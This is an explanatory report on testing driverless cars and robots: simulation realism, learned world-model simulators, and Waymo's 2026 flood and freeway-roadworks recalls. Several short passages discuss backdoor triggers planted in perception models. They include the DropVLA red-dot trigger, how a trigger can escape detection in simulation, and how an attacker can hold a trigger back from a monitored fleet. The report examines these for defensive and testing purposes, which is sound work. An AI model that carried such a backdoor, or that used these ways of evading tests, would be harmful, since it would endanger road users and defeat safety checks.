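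The rate at which new surprises appear is a better guide to how much remains undiscovered than the number of scenarios. Suppose a test fleet records 200 hazardous events, and 10 are of a kind seen only once. A statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as 10/200, or 5%. If 100 of the 200 had been one-offs, the estimate would be 50%, and the developer would have much more to learn. This gives some support to the interviewees' habit of checking whether new data still contain surprises.

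The estimate applies only to the conditions in which the fleet drove, so a low rate of surprises in Phoenix can't be used to predict the rate in snow. It also counts only events that someone noticed, and it doesn't measure how serious the next new kind will be. For rare fatal events, the developer still faces the mileage problem and may have to restart the count after a major software update.

None of these methods gives much protection against an attacker. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The separation makes sense because a calculation like the one for low sun requires a frequency, and engineers can't look one up for a planted trigger.

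The division could still leave training data unchecked at a car company. A planted trigger in a perception model looks like an ordinary performance limit, because no part is broken and the car fails only under a certain condition. Engineers who search for triggering conditions will naturally think of sun and fog before a particular sticker. Their colleagues in security may be focused on protecting the car's software updates and wireless connections. Unless the company makes someone responsible for the training data, each team may assume the other has checked it.

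A published catalogue could also help an attacker choose four ordinary conditions that never occur together in the tests.

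## Testing in simulation and the gap to the real world

A list of dangerous conditions is useful only if engineers can produce them. To test a real car on a wet road in low sun as a child steps out, they have to wait for the right weather and light, and they can't put a real child at risk. In a simulator, they can set the sun's height, the road's grip and the child's path, then repeat the scene a thousand times with small changes. They can stage a flood or a near-collision just as easily. Simulation is therefore the usual way to test rare conditions, which is why LIBERO and most falsification tools run in software.

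Passing a test in simulation is evidence about the real car only if the simulator is accurate in several ways. The simulated sun has to wash out roughly the same part of the camera image as the real one, and the simulated tyres have to grip the wet road about as well as real tyres do. The simulated child has to react to seeing the car, perhaps by stopping or running, and the driver behind has to react too. The simulator also has to include the delay between camera and brakes. At 25 mph a car covers 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so leaving out a delay of that length could turn a collision into a near miss.

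The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the physical world. It can produce two kinds of wrong test result. In a false alarm, the car fails in the simulator but would not fail on the road, so engineers waste time on a problem that doesn't exist. In a missed failure, the simulator leaves out the effect that triggers the real failure, so the car passes in simulation.

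### One small car tested four ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors on the same indoor track. They ran two driving systems on a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor. One system, a neural network trained on 50 laps in the main test room, turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other uses the depth sensor to find obstacles, then plans and follows a path around them.

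The researchers ran each system in up to four set-ups. In pure simulation, the car, the track and the sensor data were all virtual. In the second, the real car drove around the room, but its software received only simulated sensor data, which a motion-tracking system kept in sync with the car's position. In the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles drawn into it. In the fourth, everything was real.

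On an easy course, both systems completed every run in all four set-ups. The harder course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the road or hitting an obstacle.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
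| Depth sensor, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The camera system's five simulated failures on the harder course were false alarms. The network had learned from real images, and the simulator's images looked quite different. On a common image-similarity scale, where 1 means identical, the simulator's images scored 0.21 against the real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

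The depth-sensor system had the opposite problem, passing all eight simulated runs but failing half of the real ones. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the system were equally likely to fail in both settings. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the real car completed all eight runs when the researchers bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The failures therefore came from sensing, and they didn't appear in simulation because the simulator supplied cleaner data than the real sensor did.

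The simulator's physics were also inaccurate. Its car turned left in a circle 45% too tight and stopped in 12% less distance than the real one. Yet when both cars had the true obstacle positions, they took similar paths and passed every time, so the physics errors didn't change the result on this course, though they might on an icy road.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, so it looks like a good compromise, but it still needs a real car and a tracked room. It also depends on how realistically the virtual object is drawn. The drawing may be good enough for a plain obstacle, but a test with a pedestrian in reflective strips must accurately reproduce how the strips look to the camera. The experiment also covered only two rooms and used a simulator that was far from photorealistic, so the gap may be smaller with industrial tools.

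### What 235 studies measured

Two of the same researchers worked on a much wider survey, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). The team searched the Scopus database for English-language publications since 2018 that mentioned automated driving, testing and the relation between simulation and reality. They found 4,195 and kept 235, after removing 1,009 from outlets whose peer review they couldn't verify, 2,899 that weren't relevant and 52 reviews.

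Of these, 103 (44%) only try to reduce the gap, 56 (24%) only measure it and 76 (32%) do both. Nearly all report some kind of evaluation, but often of something only distantly related to a test result. The most common measures, used in 107 studies, compare sensor data or what the perception software detects in it. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions. A more realistic image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the test result if the car only just stops in time. The mapping couldn't establish how many studies had traced an error through to a changed pass or fail.

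It also separates two uses of real data that are easy to confuse. Engineers can build a simulator from real data, for instance by reconstructing a street from a car's recordings, and they can check the simulator's conclusions against real results. A simulator built entirely from real recordings can still give wrong answers, so its makers need separate data to check it. In 55 of the 235 studies, the evidence used for checking came from a real scene, real sensing and real vehicle control, and 50 of those studies included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware.

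Recordings are useful for checking simulated images but much less useful for checking a whole drive. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recording does not show what the test car's camera would have seen. Claims about how the car drives need evidence from physical runs in which its decisions affect what happens next.

The counts cover published research, so they leave out most of what companies do privately, and they don't measure how often simulators are wrong. Companies may have better methods, but the engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* described no established method for judging realism.

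### Driving inside a generated video

In a conventional simulator, people model the streets and write the physics. A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on video to predict what the sensors will show next from what they just showed and what the vehicle does. Because the network generates the images, nobody has to build a three-dimensional model of a scene such as a flooded street. The driving software receives a generated image and chooses an action, and the network then generates the next image.

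Waymo (2026) announced such a simulator in February, based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements from the car's laser scanners. Engineers can change a scene with a written request, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. The announcement gives no figures for how well simulated drives match real ones, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted the lack of benchmark results or independent evaluations. Xiaomi also runs its driving software inside a learned simulator, but the benchmark scores in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) measure video quality.

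Video quality is a poor guide to how well a model's generated car follows commands. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two public driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips. Vista's video looked more like real footage, but its generated car carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona's. Vista's car stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for an average of 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2. Both models were bad at starting and stopping, so neither would be much use for testing whether a robotaxi remains stopped beside a school bus.

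One cause is the training data, which mostly show what human drivers chose to do. They include few examples of what follows the unusual actions that software under test may well take. *WorldLens* (2025) found that several models scored well when a planner's decisions didn't affect the generated video, but when they did, the planner completed very little of its routes. A tester would have recorded many failures that the simulator probably caused.

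Learned simulators also tend to generate too narrow a range of events. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models by having each continue 200 real driving clips in 16 different ways, then comparing quantities such as the distance to the car in front with what really happened. If a model generates events at their true rates, the real outcome is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 16 generated ones, so it should be the highest or lowest in 2 cases out of 17, or 11.8%. It was the highest or lowest in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one clip, chosen to illustrate the problem, the car in front braked, but it didn't brake in any of the best model's 16 versions.

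Crash rates estimated with these models would therefore be wrong. The problem is less serious for a known trigger, because an engineer can program the car in front to brake and doesn't need the model to make it brake as often as real drivers do. None of these comparisons included Waymo's simulator, which may be considerably better.

### Predictions for robot arms

Researchers have compared learned simulators with physical trials much more openly for robot arms. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of the Veo video model adapted to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as it moved. The researchers tested eight versions of a control model on five tasks and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether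 the robot had succeeded.

The simulator ranked the eight versions well but underestimated the robot's real success rates. The researchers then used an image editor to change the starting scenes and recreated the changes on a real table. For the best control model, the simulator correctly predicted that extra soft toys would reduce success the least, a new table covering would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce it the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though it is based on only four kinds of change.

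It also revealed specific hazards. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. The researchers set up the same scene with real props, and the robot did the same thing. RoboART could not have shown this sequence because it uses only the first image of a run.

Other learned simulators make the more dangerous error of overestimating how often a robot will succeed. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, although the comparison used only five physical runs per task and control model. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing video models sometimes show a failed grasp as a completed one. Based on the line fitted to its results, a controller that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time in those models. DreamTrue's own model nearly removed this bias and cut the average error from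 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, these errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so the paper doesn't establish how well the existing models or its own would match a physical robot.

This bias matters for contextual triggers because a robot that encounters its trigger has a success rate near zero. A simulator in which some grasps succeed when they would fail in reality is least accurate in those runs.

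### Conditions that hardly appear in the footage

Waymo argues that Genie 3's broad training lets Waymo explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". This is plausible for how a scene looks. Plenty of videos show floods, even if few come from robotaxis. DeepMind's simulator also made useful predictions about toys and table coverings that the robot's control model had never encountered.

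Lidar is harder to simulate. Waymo gave the model extra training so that it could generate lidar data using what it had learned from video, and the lidar examples presumably came mostly from Waymo's own cars. Still water can reflect a laser beam away from the scanner, leaving a hole in the data where the road should be. If the cars had rarely recorded deep water, the model had few examples of this effect to learn from. It might fill the hole with a smooth, solid-looking surface, and software that would have stopped for the hole might drive on, or the reverse. Waymo can also convert ordinary phone or dashcam video into a simulation, which should make the flood look more realistic, but that footage contains no lidar data.

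Video also contains little direct information about forces. A picture of a flooded street doesn't show how deep the water is or when the tyres will lose their grip. According to *VehDyn* (2026), researchers had barely measured how faithfully driving models reproduce a vehicle's dynamics. DeepMind's simulator had similar trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

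A model trained on ordinary footage can probably show a rare condition convincingly, but a tester has much less reason to trust the sensor readings and physical effects it simulates. A planted trigger may be even harder to simulate accurately. In the DropVLA attack, moving the trigger, a red dot, from the corner of the image to the centre stopped the attack from working. A simulator that drew an attacker's object slightly wrong could easily fail to set off the trigger, and the robot would pass the test.

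### Checking a simulator against one trigger

Researchers usually judge a learned simulator by whether its predicted success rates correlate with real ones across several control models, the measure *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that this correlation depends on which control models are compared, and that a new control model may reach situations the simulator handles badly.

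A simulator can also predict average performance accurately and still be useless for testing a particular trigger. If it didn't model wheel slip, its estimate of the warehouse robot's overall success rate would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it would be wrong about every delivery on a wet floor in low light.

A better check is to run the same scene with and without the trigger, both in the simulator and on the physical machine, and compare the trigger's effect in each. On the track, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84% for a dummy in black on a lit crosswalk and didn't slow at all when the dummy also wore reflective strips. A simulator that predicted 70% and 5% would underestimate the slowing for black clothes but still show that the strips nearly eliminate it. One that predicted 84% and 80% would match the track result for black clothes but lead a tester to conclude that the strips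 were harmless.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired runs like these, with separate counts of false alarms and missed failures. They also want researchers to distinguish routine cases from those that barely pass or fail. A tester could add the strips a few at a time and see whether the real and simulated cars stop braking at about the same point. If they do, the simulator is more believable for arrangements between those tested.

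Engineers have to check the simulator against new physical results. If they have already adjusted it until it reproduced a failure, reproducing that failure again proves little about its accuracy. They may also have to repeat the check after a software update.

Oefinger and colleagues propose similar requirements for learned simulators in general. Developers would state which conditions the simulator was trained on and prevent it from giving results outside them. They would also need a way to distinguish the simulator's failures from the car's, and would have to measure how well simulated results predict real ones within the stated conditions. The researchers have tried only parts of the lower levels of this scheme, and they acknowledge that no general method yet exists for detecting when a scene falls outside what a model was trained on.

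All of these checks require someone to produce the trigger physically at least a few times, so they can't validate a simulator for a condition nobody has thought of. For a known condition, a few physical runs may be enough, because they will usually reveal a trigger that causes failure almost every time. But even 20 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 15% in that condition, and there the simulator can help by trying many more variations. A maker who can do only 20 physical runs should use them on the conditions in which a missed failure would do the most harm, including ones the car has already passed in simulation.

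## Flooded roads and freeway roadworks: finding failures in service

Track tests and simulators contain only the conditions that someone chose to include. Cars encounter other conditions on public roads, so makers of driverless cars keep testing after release. They start on a limited set of roads, watch for failures, restrict or correct the cars when they find one, and then expand again. Waymo's expansion into a new area includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

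This practice, monitored release, led to two Waymo recalls in spring 2026, one over floodwater in Texas and the other over freeway roadworks in Arizona and California.

### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and then drove into the flood.

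The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when those roads were likely to flood. It also suspended its San Antonio service and later resumed driving there without customers, as TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reports. On 24 April the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

This car would have passed a component test of flood detection. The fault was in how it responded to the water, and it affected only higher-speed roads. Waymo's report doesn't explain why speed mattered. Perhaps the designers didn't want the car to stop in fast traffic for water that is usually shallow enough to cross. That would be a sensible rule except when the water is deep.

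The fault therefore required both deep water and a fast road, and a tester who flooded a slow street might have seen the car stop correctly. One of Waymo's examples for its new simulator was a flooded cul-de-sac. The company presumably simulates other floods too, but even a perfect simulation of that scene would probably have missed this fault, because cars drive slowly in a cul-de-sac.

Waymo described its restrictions as an interim remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo doesn't appear to have announced one by early December, so the restrictions may still be the main protection.

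### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures recurred after a full cycle of restriction, repair and return to service. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the autumn, mainly from two accounts of a later recall, by Rivers and by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks |
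| 19 April | Five more cars in Phoenix do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews these events and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and, from 25 June, begins to return cars to freeways |
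| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's committee began its review nine days after the first Phoenix event, by which time five more cars had made the same mistake. All the cars run much the same software, so if one fails to recognise a closure, the next is likely to fail too, unless the first miss was a fluke. This also helps explain why the failures came in batches of five and seven.

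Waymo's report doesn't specify where the April restrictions applied or when they ended. American Bazaar (2026) reports that they covered only Phoenix, which would mean they never applied to the Bay Area cars. If they covered the whole fleet, Waymo must have lifted them in the Bay Area by 18 May. Either way, cars were driving beside roadworks there within a month of the Phoenix review. American Bazaar also reports that Waymo suspended all freeway driving after the May events.

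Limiting the restriction to Phoenix would make sense if the problem lay in that city's signs or maps. The Bay Area failures were somewhat different, and Waymo attributed them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. As with the school buses, a rule that was useful elsewhere may have sent a car where it shouldn't have gone.

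The June software addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and Waymo gave its remote assistants more ability to help. About 14 weeks passed between the return to freeways and the first event listed in the November recall. That might mean the fix worked until a later release undid it, or that the cars met few closures of the kind that had caused trouble. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

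Wilkins reports that the update on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three cars entered such lanes days later. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says the cars entered the lanes on 5 November, which would be before the update. The later date is more likely because Rivers and Wilkins both drew on the recall documents.

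### Keeping cars away from the hazard

Waymo's first response to both problems was to narrow the operational design domain. It could do this within a day because engineers don't have to understand a fault to keep cars away from the place where it occurs. The restriction also protects people while engineers look for the cause.

Keeping cars away from a hazardous condition works only if someone can predict where it will occur. Weather controls can keep cars off low-lying roads during a storm, but a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. A map can include planned roadworks but not a lane that police closed two minutes ago.

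Withdrawing from every freeway removes most of that uncertainty but has greater drawbacks. In November, Waymo had been using freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most of its service could continue. But some trips now take longer and use streets with more pedestrians and junctions, so part of the risk has moved from freeways to those streets.

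A restriction that keeps cars away from closed freeway lanes also prevents Waymo from learning in service whether the next version of its software can handle them. To find out, Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter.

### Trying new software on part of the fleet

In a staged release, the developer installs a new version on a few cars, looks for problems and then installs it on more. If a fault appears early, most of the fleet never gets the faulty version. Waymo installed its June software over 13 days.

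The first stage can be too small to find anything. In 2025 Waymo's cars averaged about 650 miles a week each. If a new version caused one failure every 100,000 miles, 50 cars would have only a 28% chance of showing it in their first week, while 500 cars would have a 96% chance. The full fleet of about 3,000 would produce around 20 failures a week. The cars also have to be in the right places, since cars in a dry city would not reveal a fault that occurs only in floods.

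The school bus fault went undetected through an early stage of this kind. The software reached most of the fleet about a month after its first release, and the first event Waymo knows of came after that.

A developer can also run the new version silently on live sensor data while the old version drives. Engineers then examine the moments when the two would have acted differently. This exposes nobody to the new version's mistakes, and it could have been very useful in the school bus case, because the old version would have stayed stopped when the new one would have moved.

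Silent running doesn't find a fault that the old and new software share. If both would slow down and drive into deep water, there is no difference for engineers to investigate. The comparison also becomes less informative after the first difference between their decisions, because the sensors keep recording what follows from the old version's choice.

Once a version is on the road, the developer can track safety indicators across the whole fleet, such as hard braking, traffic violations or entries into closed lanes. If cars enter closed lanes independently and on average once a week, five or more entries in a week would happen by chance only about once in 270 weeks, so the developer should investigate such a week. This only works if the developer already tracks the relevant indicator. A company that counted only collisions would have recorded nothing unusual in Phoenix.

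### Incidents that never become crash reports

American rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA. These reports let outsiders rely less on the statistics a company chooses to publish, but they cover only a small part of what goes wrong. TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 roadworks events in the June recall caused a collision or an injury, so a database of crashes would not include them.

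Some incidents became public because bystanders saw them. In early November, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police weave across every lane to slow the cars behind them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited this incident along with the roadworks when it restricted the company.

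Regulators would learn more if companies also had to report when their cars enter closed roads and how many closures the cars encounter. Companies might object that this would penalise those whose cars detect closures best, since a car that doesn't recognise a closure may not record entering one. Checking the cars' routes against official records of roadworks would catch many of these unrecorded entries.

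### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Fleet monitoring finds a problem after at least one car has encountered it. A runtime monitor is supposed to help that first car by raising an alarm when the car's sensor data or internal activity looks unlike normal driving.

Harmless things can be unfamiliar too, and a monitor may flag them. In one test of TMT, the robot-arm monitor, the false alarm rate rose from 0.6% on familiar tasks to 8.57% on new ones.

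Those rates come from a simulated arm, but they give an idea of the workload. If 3,000 robotaxis each made 20 trips a day, false alarms on 0.6% of trips would mean 360 a day, which a team of remote assistants could handle. At 8.57%, there would be about 5,100. The higher rate would be most likely in a new city, where the company would also most need the monitor.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs might not have helped much in either recall. In San Antonio, the software had already detected the water. Waymo's cars constantly encounter cones and closure signs, so the monitor might have classified those scenes as normal. The failure came from how the cars responded to the objects, or from how the objects were arranged.

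A different kind of monitor checks the planned path against a simple rule, such as not crossing a line of cones unless a worker or a remote assistant has confirmed the route. It can catch a bad decision in a familiar scene, but somebody has to think of the rule, and the car has to detect the cones. Detection was a problem for Tesla's poor-visibility warning, which relied on the impaired cameras.

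### When stopping is dangerous

After an alarm, the machine needs a safe fallback. For a vehicle, this is usually a simple controller that stops it at the roadside if possible, or in its lane with the hazard lights on. Engineers try to keep this controller separate from the main software so that one fault can't disable both, and simple enough to check thoroughly. A factory arm can often stop where it is and wait for a person.

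A stationary car on a fast road is itself a hazard. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 100 metres to stop. If a bend hides the robotaxi until the last 60 metres, the driver will hit it or have to swerve.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal filing about a Waymo car in Mountain View, California, in April 2026. The car's front tyre hit debris near a highway ramp, and it stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The collision also involved a passenger car. The filing lists the Waymo car's speed as 0 mph, so the passenger car may have hit it after it stopped. Nobody reported an injury.

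Moving out of the way also has risks. In another filing copied by Platform Aeronaut, a crash left a Waymo car turned across two freeway lanes. The car pulled forward twice to try to get off the freeway, and its front left corner made contact again, though waiting for help in the middle of the freeway might have been worse.

The fallback therefore needs testing under its own conditions, including bends, heavy traffic, damaged wheels and missing hard shoulders. The car also has to start the fallback early. If it does so 200 metres before a flood, it can look for a side road or slow down gradually. If it waits until the water's edge, it has to either enter the water or brake sharply and risk being hit from behind.

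### People who never agreed to a test

Monitored release exposes vehicles to conditions that few testers would have thought to list. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Testers would probably include hand signals in a test catalogue, but they could more easily overlook the case where the officer is hidden partway through an instruction.

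In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that the cars will have to encounter such situations and learn to handle them one recall at a time, much as human drivers learn from experience. That is probably true of many such situations, but the first encounter can end in a collision, and the people on the road haven't agreed to take part in the learning process.

In a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple described a Waymo car speeding through a construction zone in May with police behind it. Passengers at least chose to ride in the car, even though they didn't choose the fault, but construction workers had no say in either. Workers rely on cones to keep traffic out, and a car that drives between the cones removes that protection, even if it would probably have braked for anyone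 it detected.

The approach also favours large companies. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once every million miles. At Waymo's 2025 rate of two million miles a week, its fleet would meet it about twice a week. A competitor with 30 cars driving the same distance each would wait a year on average, and would need about three years for a 95% chance of meeting it. That competitor could report a clean record for a long time because it had driven so little.

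Sharing incidents between companies would reduce the disadvantage. A description of the San Antonio flood would let any developer test whether its cars stop for floodwater on a fast road, although companies may hesitate to give competitors such details.

Monitored release is much weaker against planted triggers, because an attacker can keep the trigger object away from the cars until the company has gained confidence and added more of them. If the company can suspend its whole fleet quickly, it could limit the damage, but only after the first cars had failed.

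### A good average and a bad place

Waymo's strongest argument for keeping its cars on the road while it fixes faults is its crash record. Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes, the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a figure Potter and Rivers both mention. If the comparison is fair, keeping the cars off the road until engineers had found every contextual failure would cause more injuries than it prevented, because people would do more of the driving.

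That supports keeping the service running on ordinary streets, but it is a poor reason to keep cars with a known fault on freeways, because Waymo can restrict freeway driving without stopping the street service. The comparison also combines all the miles Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver, so it can't show how they behave beside roadworks.

Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance, and driverless cars have 18, or 82% fewer. Suppose also that a fault makes the driverless cars 20 times as dangerous as human drivers near closed lanes, where one in a thousand of the human drivers' crashes would have happened. The fault adds about two crashes, and the overall reduction falls from 82% to 80%. Passengers in general are still much safer than with a human driver, but people working in the closed lanes face 20 times the risk they would from human drivers.

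The fault may not appear in the average. Thirteen cars entered freeway roadworks in April and May without hitting anything, so those events added no crashes to the record, even though each outcome depended on where the workers and machines happened to be.

Before California reopens its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars, the company has to show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter, who adds that the DMV has given no timeline. If the cars encountered 300 varied closures without wrongly entering one, Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that they enter fewer than about 1% of such closures. Waymo can collect that evidence with specialists behind the wheel, provided it counts as a failure every closure where a specialist had to intervene.
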